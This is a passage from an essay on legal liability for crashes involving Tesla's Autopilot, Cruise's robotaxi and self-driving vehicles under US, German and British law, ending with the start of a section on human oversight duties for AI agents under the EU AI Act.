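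The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's name for the system and its marketing undercut the warnings in its manual. Before McGee bought the car, Tesla had aired a commercial with text describing the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". That description nearly defines a nominal operator, but Tesla later told the court that the driver was in control and solely to blame. However, there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not believe that statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had influenced his purchase.

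The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee had been careless. They argued that the system encouraged drivers to relax, that his carelessness was a foreseeable result, and that a manufacturer must guard against such carelessness. Federal regulators had similarly found that Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers with steering and speed control that encouraged drivers to trust it.

### Tesla's defence

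Tesla argued that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash because he was speeding, had his foot on the accelerator and was not looking at the road. It also argued that no change to Autopilot would have stopped him from reaching for a phone, which people had done in ordinary cars for years. The plaintiffs' experts conceded points that supported this argument. Moore accepted that McGee could have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot, and that drivers without it also ran the stop sign at that junction. The other expert, Mary Cummings, agreed that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone in a car without Autopilot.

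The second part of Tesla's defence relied on a Florida rule that juries judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that none of the most advanced 2019 vehicles could have avoided this crash at McGee's speed, and that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable car with all the features they wanted. Tesla's automatic braking was designed to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane, not to the side of an SUV parked off the road.

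Several business groups developed this argument on appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They pointed out that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms, and a car that brakes suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. They also argued that the verdict penalises safety features. The plaintiffs claimed only that cars with Autopilot needed geofencing and a driver-facing camera, so Tesla might have reduced its liability by selling the same car without driver assistance, even if such assistance prevents more crashes than it causes.

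Tesla also said that it had given McGee ample warning. Before first using the system, he had to accept an on-screen statement of its limits, and each time he switched it on, he was shown a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. He had not read the manual, which included a warning that relying on cruise control to avoid a collision could cause death. The Chamber added that nobody needs a warning that it is dangerous to speed through a stop sign while looking for a phone.

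The defence is strongest on braking. If the car was built to let a driver's foot override its brakes, the driver had the kind of authority that human-control rules require. The defence is weaker on monitoring and geofencing, because General Motors had sold a system with both since 2017. The incentive argument also assumes that a manufacturer must either offer no assistance or bear unlimited liability for it, but Tesla could have kept Autopilot and made its lockout last longer.

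### Why the judge sent the case to a jury

Bloom rejected the argument that McGee's admissions made him solely responsible for the result. McGee had accepted responsibility for driving safely, but under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, and a defect need not be the main one if it contributed substantially.

The judge also focused the question about warnings on the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which was less obvious than the danger of distracted driving. Because the on-screen messages did not mention injury or death, Bloom regarded them as closer to instructions than warnings. A driver who has not read a manual normally cannot win a claim that its warnings were inadequate, but this manual was on the car's touchscreen, and a jury could decide whether Tesla had made it too hard to find.

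This reasoning limits what a manufacturer can gain from a human-control requirement. The driver's duty remained in force, but the court treated it only as evidence of the driver's fault, not as evidence that the car was safe for that driver to use.

### What the jury awarded

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury valued the loss to Benavides's parents at $59 million. It valued Angulo's injuries at $70 million, and Tesla complained that this was more than the $54 million the plaintiffs had asked for.

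| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides family | $59.00m | $19.47m | $39.53m |
| Angulo | $70.00m | $23.10m | $46.90m |
| Both | $129.00m | $42.57m | $86.43m |

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed $242.57 million. Including McGee's share of the compensation, the jury's awards totaled $329 million, and Tesla owed about 74% of that although it was one-third at fault.

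McGee had already settled, so he does not have to pay the 67% share the jury gave him, but that share still reduces what the victims can collect. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only their own share of compensation, so the plaintiffs cannot collect the $86.43 million assigned to McGee from Tesla. A private driver will rarely have that much money or insurance. Each percentage point of fault that a jury moves from the manufacturer to the driver would cost these victims $1.29 million they could realistically collect, so a rule that makes the driver responsible can leave injured people worse off.

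Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. After the trial, it asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the plaintiffs had prejudiced the jury by citing Musk's predictions and other accidents and by accusing Tesla of hiding data. Judge Bloom had earlier found no bad faith in Tesla's handling of the data. But Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

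Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The latest entry on its case page is from 9 July 2026, when several of Tesla's supporters filed briefs.

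Much of the argument is about the punitive damages. Before the trial, Bloom allowed the plaintiffs to seek them because a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had shown "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, replies that this is inconsistent with how the plaintiffs tried the case. They relied only on strict liability, which requires no fault, while Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, proved by clear and convincing evidence.

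The Foundation argues that courts should not punish a manufacturer that met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse, or played a smaller part in the harm than someone else. It says all three apply to Tesla. It relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused in 2025 to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom had distinguished *Banner* because it was decided at an earlier stage, but the Foundation points out that both sides had finished gathering evidence by then.

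Even if punitive damages are available, the parties dispute how large they can be. Florida usually caps them at three times compensatory damages. The plaintiffs apply this cap to the whole $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla applies it only to its own $42.57 million share. The Chamber defends Tesla's method with the example of a company that is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss. The company would owe $10,000 in compensatory damages, but the plaintiffs' method would allow up to $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times as much.

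Tesla's side relies on a 2023 decision in which Florida's Supreme Court ruled for a tobacco company. The court found a $16 million punitive award excessive compared with the $150,000 in compensation that the company owed after a reduction for the smoker's share of the fault. The appeals court may have to decide whether the same rule applies when a third person, such as McGee, shares the fault. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of compensation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one cap.

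| Possible result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57m | $200.00m | $242.57m |
| Cap based on Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to compensation | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |
| Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

Only the last result would shift all legal responsibility back to the driver. The others would keep the 67–33 split and change how severely Tesla is punished for its share.

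### Other verdicts and settlements

One verdict is too little evidence of how juries usually decide. In 2023, Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot. In the first, a driver sued after her car swerved into a kerb on a city street. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself, and they blamed the driver's distraction. The second was over a crash that killed a driver and injured his two passengers, and the jury found no manufacturing defect.

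The first trial and *Benavides* involved different kinds of claimants. A driver who sues has to explain why they ignored a warning addressed to them. Benavides and Angulo never agreed to Tesla's terms, never saw its warnings and did nothing to cause the crash, so the jury had an obvious reason to consider everyone who might have prevented it.

Many other cases settle, so no court decides how to divide the fault. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another lawsuit in September 2026. Companies have good reason to settle cases they expect to lose, so public verdicts may overstate how often manufacturers win.

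### The Gardena prosecution

On 29 December 2019, eight months after the Key Largo crash, another Model S on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Honda. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in 2021. This was widely thought to be the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver using a partial automation system sold to the public.

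At a hearing in 2022, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors indicated a hand on the steering wheel, the Associated Press reported. Crash data showed that nobody braked in the six minutes before the collision. The driver may therefore have passed the car's attention check without braking for a red light. A police officer testified that signs at the end of the motorway warned drivers to slow down.

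The driver pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and in June 2023 the judge sentenced him to two years of probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. The victims' families sued both Tesla and the driver, so they could ask a civil court to consider the car's design, which the criminal case had not done.

The prosecution was reasonable, because a driver approaching the end of a motorway has signs, a red light and usually plenty of time to react, and partial automation removes none of these. The case ended in a plea, however, so no jury decided how much Autopilot's design should reduce a driver's guilt.

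The driver in Key Largo, McGee, received an even milder response, a citation for careless driving, according to the lawsuit tracker Tesla on Trial. Two drivers ran red signals with Autopilot on in the same year, both with fatal results, yet the authorities seem to have treated them very differently, so the driver's duty does not automatically lead to a serious charge.

### San Francisco: a crash with nobody in the driver's seat

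On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver in a Nissan hit the woman first, threw her into the taxi's path, and fled. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

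There was no one in the Cruise car to charge or blame, so attention turned to the company. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

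Three financial penalties followed in 2024.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

The last was a criminal fine. Cruise admitted the offence under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree to drop a charge if the company meets certain conditions. The penalties totalled about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told officials or left out rather than for dragging the pedestrian. If Cruise had reported the crash fully, it might have faced no fine or criminal case.

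The commercial consequences were much larger. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars to change their software, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff. It also settled with the pedestrian, reportedly for at least $8 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and the competition.

The permit suspension took every car with the same software off the road, which prosecuting a driver cannot do. The criminal case after Gardena dealt with one driver, and other owners could go on using Autopilot. Removing the human from the car did not lead to criminal liability for the injury, but it meant the company could not blame an inattentive driver.

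### Experiments on who gets the blame

Juries bring their own ideas about responsibility to these cases. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested such ideas in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. A primary driver drove the car and a secondary driver could step in, and the researchers varied whether each was a human or a machine.

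In some stories, only one of the two drivers made a mistake. For example, the primary driver was steering safely until the secondary driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Participants put more blame on the driver that had erred, whether human or machine. In other stories, both drivers made a mistake. The primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian, and the secondary driver failed to correct the error. In these stories, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

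The second kind of story matters most for partial automation, because nearly every Level 2 crash that reaches a court involves a system that did not avoid a hazard and a driver who did not intervene. The researchers concluded that juries might react too weakly to faults in automated cars and suggested that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

In a later experiment closer to the problem of nominal operators, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested whether people take account of how automation weakens a driver's ability to take over. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) reports that participants recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. This result is the best experimental support for Elish's idea of a moral crumple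 zone.

By contrast, *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that when a human and automation shared control of a car, participants judged crashes caused by the automation more harshly than those caused by the human. They also gave more blame to the automation and its makers, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) also found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in comparable situations.

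People seem to judge a machine harshly when it is clearly the one at fault and less harshly when a careless human is also to blame, which would reconcile the findings. If so, a human-control requirement affects blame by making sure that such a human is usually available. The evidence comes from short written stories, though, and participants heard no experts, saw no company documents and did not have to agree on a verdict.

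The Key Largo jury fits this pattern only in part. It assigned the driver two-thirds of the fault, broadly in line with Awad's results, but it also reacted strongly against the manufacturer, imposing $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors had heard about McGee's 23 strikeouts and Tesla's marketing, and such evidence may change people's view of a company more than their view of the driver.

### How much of the liability the human bears

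In the criminal cases, only the humans have been held liable for deaths. The Gardena driver and the Tempe operator were both convicted, and neither Tesla nor Uber was charged over those crashes. Neither person went to prison, but a conviction for a death is still a heavy consequence. In the San Francisco case, where no human was in the car, nobody was charged for what the car did, and the company was charged only over its false report.

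In civil cases the human usually bears part of the liability, and sometimes most or all of it. The driver bore all the blame in the first California trial and two-thirds of the fault in the Key Largo case, though Tesla owed far more money in the latter because of an unusually large punitive award. That award may not survive the appeal, and without it Tesla would bear only the one-third share that the jury assigned to it. These outcomes depend on general liability law, so a statute that gives the user immunity could change them.

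The convicted drivers and McGee all had a real chance to prevent the harm, so their cases do not establish that American courts punish people who lacked effective control. They do show that courts can hold drivers to a duty to supervise and also hold manufacturers to a duty to design for drivers who sometimes fail to supervise. Criminal law has so far enforced only the driver's duty.

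## Statutes that moved responsibility away from the driver

The drivers in those cases were held to rules written for people who steer and brake for themselves. Germany, Britain and some US states have since rewritten the rules for cars that drive themselves. Five questions help compare the reforms: who is legally the driver, what the human must still do, when the human must resume driving, who pays a victim, and whom the authorities can punish.

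None of the reforms protects the driver of a partially automated car. In Germany, for example, looking away from the road in a car with only driver assistance can still count as negligence, according to a Bundestag paper on the country's law. The drivers in Key Largo and Gardena would have been just as exposed to liability under the new rules.

### Germany's driver who may look away

According to the Bundestag's research service, Level 3 driving was unlawful or at least legally doubtful in Germany until 2017 because it lets drivers turn their attention to other things. An amendment to the German Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), permitted it from 21 June 2017.

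Whoever switches on the system remains the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over at any time. The driver must take over without undue delay if the system asks, or if the driver notices, or should have noticed from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

A duty to act unprompted makes sense for someone who sees smoke coming from the bonnet, but it is harder to apply to someone who was lawfully reading email when the car began to drift across lane markings. A court decides after the crash whether the danger was obvious, and by then it is bound to look clearer than it did at the time.

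The Act also requires the system to request a takeover with "sufficient" time in reserve, but does not specify how many seconds. In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), the consumer federation vzbv objected that the draft did not define a timely request or the "intended use" of a system. UN Regulation 157, which normally allows ten seconds, has since filled part of the gap.

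German law makes a vehicle's keeper, roughly the person or company that runs it at their own expense, pay for the harm it causes regardless of fault. Compulsory insurance covers this. The driver is also liable unless they show they were not at fault. The 2017 amendment doubled the limit on this liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million where an automated system was in use. A victim can claim without first establishing whether the human or the software failed. In Key Largo, by contrast, each percentage point of fault the jury assigned to the driver reduced what the victims could realistically collect.

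Under the 2017 reform, a careful driver has different duties, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver, and the authorities still look first at that person if the car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the system meets the legal requirements, but the new provisions contain no fine for manufacturers over how the car drives.

### Germany's technical supervisor

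A second German law, which took effect on 28 July 2021, covers vehicles that need no driver within an approved operating area. Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* explains that a natural person must still act as the vehicle's technical supervisor. Germany may have kept a named human partly because the law took effect almost a year before Article 34bis relaxed the treaty's driver requirement.

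The supervisor does not drive the vehicle remotely and need not watch it continuously. If, for example, a delivery lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor data about the situation. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre is safe. The supervisor must also switch the system off when the vehicle signals that this is needed, and contact the passengers after an emergency stop. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop.

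Most of the other duties fall on the keeper, who must maintain the vehicle, store its data and make sure the supervisor's work gets done. Under the implementing ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the keeper must prove that someone can switch the system off and release manoeuvres at any time throughout the operating area. The law suits companies that run fleets. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observed that a private person who wanted a car for their own use could hardly meet the keeper's duties.

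The keeper again pays victims regardless of fault and must also insure the supervisor. Because the supervisor is not a driver, the law does not presume they were at fault, so a victim who sued them would have to prove carelessness. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, secure its radio link and offer training to the people who run it. The federal vehicle authority must revoke the vehicle's permit if the manufacturer withholds important data or falsifies test results.

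### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain went further than Germany in protecting the person behind the wheel. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, meaning they can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring them in order to intervene. The user-in-charge is a person in such a vehicle who could drive it but is not driving.

The user-in-charge counts as the driver for most legal purposes, so they must still be sober and hold a licence, but they commit no offence arising from how the car drives itself. They are still responsible for unpaid tolls, for a badly parked car they have walked away from, and for offences that follow if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it should not. They also commit an offence if they switch on the system when the car is in an obviously dangerous state.

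The duty to drive returns through a transition demand, in which the car tells the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. The Act gives no number of seconds for this period either, but it requires the government to make rules so that:

- anyone who might be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- the period is long enough to prepare for driving and take control
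- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives a second signal when the period ends, and copes safely if nobody takes over.

The immunity ends with the period, unless the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with the lack of a response. A user-in-charge who takes over just before a crash is also not guilty of an offence that the car had set in motion, unless their own driving then fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

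Unlike a German driver, the user-in-charge has no general duty to notice that the car is driving badly. This gives them a much clearer rule to follow, but someone who sees the car heading for a cyclist and does nothing may commit no driving offence. The German rule covers that case better, though it makes every driver guess what a court would later consider obvious.

### The companies behind a British self-driving car

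Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. The entity will usually be a company, and must have a good reputation and sound finances. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the government can order the entity to prevent similar violations, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. It can also suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

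A vehicle with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, will also need a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The entity avoids penalties for a traffic violation only if the operator's failure was the sole cause. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies.

The entity does not commit a crime merely because its authorised car speeds. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding information that the rules require, is a crime, and convicted individuals can face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the missing information would have warned about. Cruise's fines in California were also for what it told officials, not for how its car drove. Penalising dishonesty makes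 sense because regulators depend on companies' data, but when a company honestly reports a dangerous system, the government has to use its other powers.

Britain handles compensation through an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The person behind the wheel can also claim for their own injuries.

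### How much of the British Act is in force

Most of these protections do not yet apply. The immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government consulted on a draft statement until 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) called the draft a sensible foundation. Pinsent Masons reports that the government intends to implement the Act in 2027.

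The permit rules for passenger services have applied since 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government issues these permits, but needs Transport for London's consent for services in the capital. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that companies were testing vehicles there but had not launched a service.

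From 7 January 2027, businesses may use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" to market a vehicle to British users only if the vehicle can legally drive itself. Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self-driving vehicles in the UK* (2026) describes a broader offence that covers any communication likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself, even if it avoids those terms. These rules address the information users receive, which is one of the conditions of effective control. The name "Full Self-Driving", which Tesla dropped in Europe, contains one of the restricted terms.

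### Texas makes the software the operator

Some American states have changed who or what counts as the operator of a car. Texas used to treat the owner of an automated driving system as the operator, but only for judging whether the vehicle had obeyed traffic laws. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, in effect since September 2025, makes the system the operator while it is engaged. No licensed human has to be in the vehicle.

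Software cannot pay a fine, so the police issue any citation to the vehicle's owner or, for a commercial driverless service, to the company that holds the state's authorisation. The rule that makes the system the operator covers Levels 3 to 5, but the citation rule covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. The statute therefore does not specify who receives the citation when the system is the operator of a Level 3 car.

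The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' guidance for police, *SB 2807 LE Handout*, describes the operator as the entity or person who causes the system to engage. That could suggest that a passenger who presses a start button is the operator, but under the statute the operator is the system.

Companies in Texas have needed authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver since 28 May 2026. The rules were looser when Tesla started its service there. The application consists largely of the company's own statements, such as that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and stop safely after a failure, and the department must approve an application that is in order. If the department later finds a vehicle dangerous, it generally has to give the company a reasonable period to fix the problem before suspending the authorisation.

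The statute requires insurance but does not establish who owes damages when the software drives badly. Making the system the operator means the passenger is no longer legally treated as the driver. It does not give an injured person a defendant who can pay, so that person still has to rely on general liability law.

### What it takes to ticket a company

An officer who stops a speeding car can ticket the licensed driver inside. If nobody is in the car, the state first has to decide whom to hold responsible. It then needs a way to reach them, evidence that the automated system was driving, and a penalty that affects a company.

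Several of the new provisions deal with these practical problems. Britain's Act requires a public register that names the entity behind each vehicle, and an address where the government can send notices at any time. Texas lets officers look up a vehicle's authorisation online and requires commercial operators to explain how emergency services can tell that the system is engaged.

Choosing a penalty is harder when the responsible party is a company. Points on a licence eventually take a dangerous driver off the road, but a company has no driving licence, and an ordinary speeding fine would be trivial to it. However, penalising a company could have a wider effect than ticketing one driver, because a company that corrects its software can change how every car in its fleet drives.

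California concentrated on this second effect. A spokesperson for its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the Miami Herald that the state wanted to close a gap in how it handled moving violations by autonomous vehicles. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV then investigates and decides what the company has to fix. Regulations the DMV adopted in April let it limit a fleet's size, or where, how fast and in what weather the fleet drives. It can also suspend or revoke the permit.

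The notice carries no fixed penalty. Land Line, a trucking publication, reported critics' complaint that the underlying statute, AB 1777, does not specify what happens to a company that receives one. The department's regulations specify some of the consequences but leave much to its discretion. That discretion suits software faults, since one illegal turn may call for a correction and fifty may call for a suspension. But it also means the notices will achieve little if the department does not follow them up.

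### A speeding car that asks for help

The British and German rules lead to different results in the same crash. Suppose Nadia is reading while her own self-driving car drives itself at 80 mph on a motorway with a 70 mph limit. The car tells her to take over within ten seconds. Six seconds and about 215 metres later, while she is putting down her book, it hits a broken-down van and injures the van's driver. In the table, the car has the necessary approval in each country, and the British rules are fully in force.

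| | Britain | Germany, under the 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's legal position | User-in-charge | Driver |
| The speeding | Not her offence; the company can face a penalty | Her offence only if she was at fault, for example because she noticed it and did nothing |
| Not taking over within six seconds | No driving offence, because the period was still running | A breach only if her delay was undue |
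| Who pays the van driver | Nadia's insurer | Nadia's insurer, because she is the keeper |
| Whom the insurer can pursue | The manufacturer, if it was responsible | The manufacturer, if the car was defective |

The van driver should get compensation in both countries, so the main difference is Nadia's exposure to prosecution. In Germany she could argue that she cannot be expected to take over in six seconds when the system offered her ten. This is a good argument, but the statute does not guarantee that it will succeed. In Britain she can rely on the Act itself, which also requires the car to keep driving safely and legally until the period ends.

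To rely on the immunity under British law, however, Nadia would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence will be the car's records, which may be held by the company that would face the blame if she did not. The Act allows the government to make companies share information with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers, and Nadia's protection may depend on how well those rules work.

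If the car had crashed after twelve seconds, Nadia would normally have lost her immunity, but she could still argue that the car failed to handle her lack of response safely. If she had grabbed the wheel after five seconds and hit the van anyway, her liability would depend on whether a careful and competent driver would have done better with one second left.

Events would unfold differently under Germany's 2021 law, because the vehicle does not prompt a passenger to drive. It must stop safely on its own and notify the technical supervisor. If it sped into the van before doing so, the keeper would pay, and the supervisor would not yet have received a notification to respond to.

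### Whether the technical supervisor is a new nominal operator

The German supervisor is better placed than a Level 2 driver on all four conditions of effective control. The vehicle must send the data the supervisor needs to decide, and the supervisor has no duty to release a manoeuvre unless the data are good enough. The vehicle can usually wait at a standstill, which gives the supervisor time. The manufacturer must offer training, and the authorities can ask for proof of the supervisor's qualifications. In some situations the supervisor can also choose a manoeuvre rather than only accept or reject one, which the payment clerk with two buttons could not do.

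Workload could undo much of this, because the Act's list of supervisory duties sets no limit on how many vehicles one person may look after. If a supervisor has 20 vehicles and each needs a minute of help twice an hour, the supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, which looks manageable. But if a power failure stops all 20 at once, the last one waits 19 minutes, with passengers inside and traffic behind it. A supervisor in that position will be tempted to approve any proposed action.

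The records would then show that a named person released the manoeuvre. German law requires the keeper to store the time of each release, and the authorities can obtain the supervisor's name. The keeper must also store data on transmission delay and available bandwidth, which could help a supervisor show that the information arrived too late. The records may protect or incriminate the supervisor, depending on whether anyone also records how many other requests were waiting.

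A technical supervisor could not prevent a crash in which the vehicle fails to recognise a problem, as Uber's did in Tempe. The German law does not require them to, since they need not monitor the vehicle continuously. The supervisor is therefore a poor safeguard against mistakes the system does not detect, but is also less likely to be made a scapegoat for those mistakes.

Remote driving is riskier for the human than remote assistance. A remote driver controls the vehicle and can lose that control at once if the picture freezes or a command is delayed, while a remote assistant only advises a vehicle that drives itself. California's new regulations set licensing and training standards for both jobs. Germany has dealt with remotely driven vehicles in a separate regulation, and the European Commission's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* sets out the draft. Such standards help with competence,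 but even a skilled remote driver cannot brake in time for something that appears on the screen too late.

Britain's licensed operator is less likely to become a moral crumple zone, because the licence holder is responsible for the journey, not the employee who was watching the screen. The clearest risk in the British Act is that the government may require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it provides. If that information is false, the individual also commits the offence, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. The individual can be guilty even if the company escapes conviction by proving that it took such precautions itself.

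This rule makes sense because a senior engineer who knows they may go to prison will check the safety data carefully. The nominee must also agree to the nomination. But the rule does not require the company to give the nominee authority to correct the data or delay a submission. A junior compliance officer with an impressive title could end up much like the clerk in the payment example.

### A driver's duty of care for the computer

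The American scholars William Widen (law) and Philip Koopman (engineering) have proposed a simpler way to move civil responsibility. The law would treat the automated system as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the manufacturer would pay.

This would change what a victim has to prove. A claim over a defective design may need experts to examine the software and identify a reasonable alternative, as in Key Largo. Under the proposal, a victim whose light was green could show that the automated car ran a red one. The court would judge the driving without having to find the fault in the code. The approach would also give victims a defendant who can pay in a state such as Texas, where the system is already the operator under the statute.

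The law already holds human drivers liable for negligent crashes without crediting them for the accidents they avoided. A driver who negligently hits someone after thirty years of careful driving is still liable. Applying the same rule to manufacturers means that a fleet's maker would pay for ten crashes the fleet caused by driving badly, even if it prevented a hundred that humans would have caused. Manufacturers can object that this punishes a system that is safer than people overall, but it treats them the same way as human drivers.

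A human standard may also fit machines badly. A car with radar might detect a pedestrian when it is too dark for any human to see, and a rule that requires only what a careful human would have done could excuse the car for not braking. Courts could deal with this by keeping product liability as a second route to compensation. The manufacturer also may not control everything that affects the driving, for example when an owner neglects to clean the sensors. Shared fault can handle that, though it brings back some of the argument over causes that the proposal was meant to avoid.

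A more basic objection is that software cannot be careless, so it would be more honest to compensate victims without looking for negligence. Germany's keeper liability and Britain's insurance scheme come close to doing this, so applying negligence law to software would add less there than in American states where victims must prove fault or a defect. Even in those states, it works best when the computer does all the driving. In a Level 2 car, the human and the computer would have the same duty, and the court would still have to divide the fault between them.

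## What laws require of people who oversee AI agents

Traffic law deals with one task, but an AI agent may screen job applicants for one company and reorganise files for another. Legislators had other AI systems in mind when they wrote most of the rules that now apply to agents, and many of the duties depend on what the agent does.

The rules also differ in when they require a person to act. Suppose a company's agent reads 1,000 job applications a day and rejects most of them.

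- *Approval*: a recruiter decides each application before the agent sends a reply. At three minutes each, this takes 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time recruiters.
- *Monitoring*: the agent replies by itself while a recruiter watches and can stop it, for example if it suddenly starts rejecting nearly everyone.
- *Review*: a recruiter checks 50 of the day's decisions afterwards, which takes two and a half hours, and reopens any that were wrong.

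Only approval gives someone a chance to prevent each mistake. Monitoring can stop an ongoing fault if it is visible from outside. Review can reveal patterns, but it helps a wrongly rejected applicant only if the job is still open. In this example, approval takes 20 times as much staff time as review, so it matters who chooses between them.

### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on how it is used. An annex to the Act lists particular high-risk uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, border control, and courts and elections. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, gives examples such as software that screens CVs, allocates tasks to workers or assesses creditworthiness. AI that serves as a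 safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk.

The recruitment agent is therefore high-risk, but an agent that books meeting rooms is not. The Act probably doesn't help the clerk with two buttons, because paying suppliers is not on the list. Even in a listed area, Article 6 exempts a system that does only narrow or preparatory work, such as converting CVs to a common format, unless it profiles people. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone whose agent answers their private email has no oversight duty under the Act.

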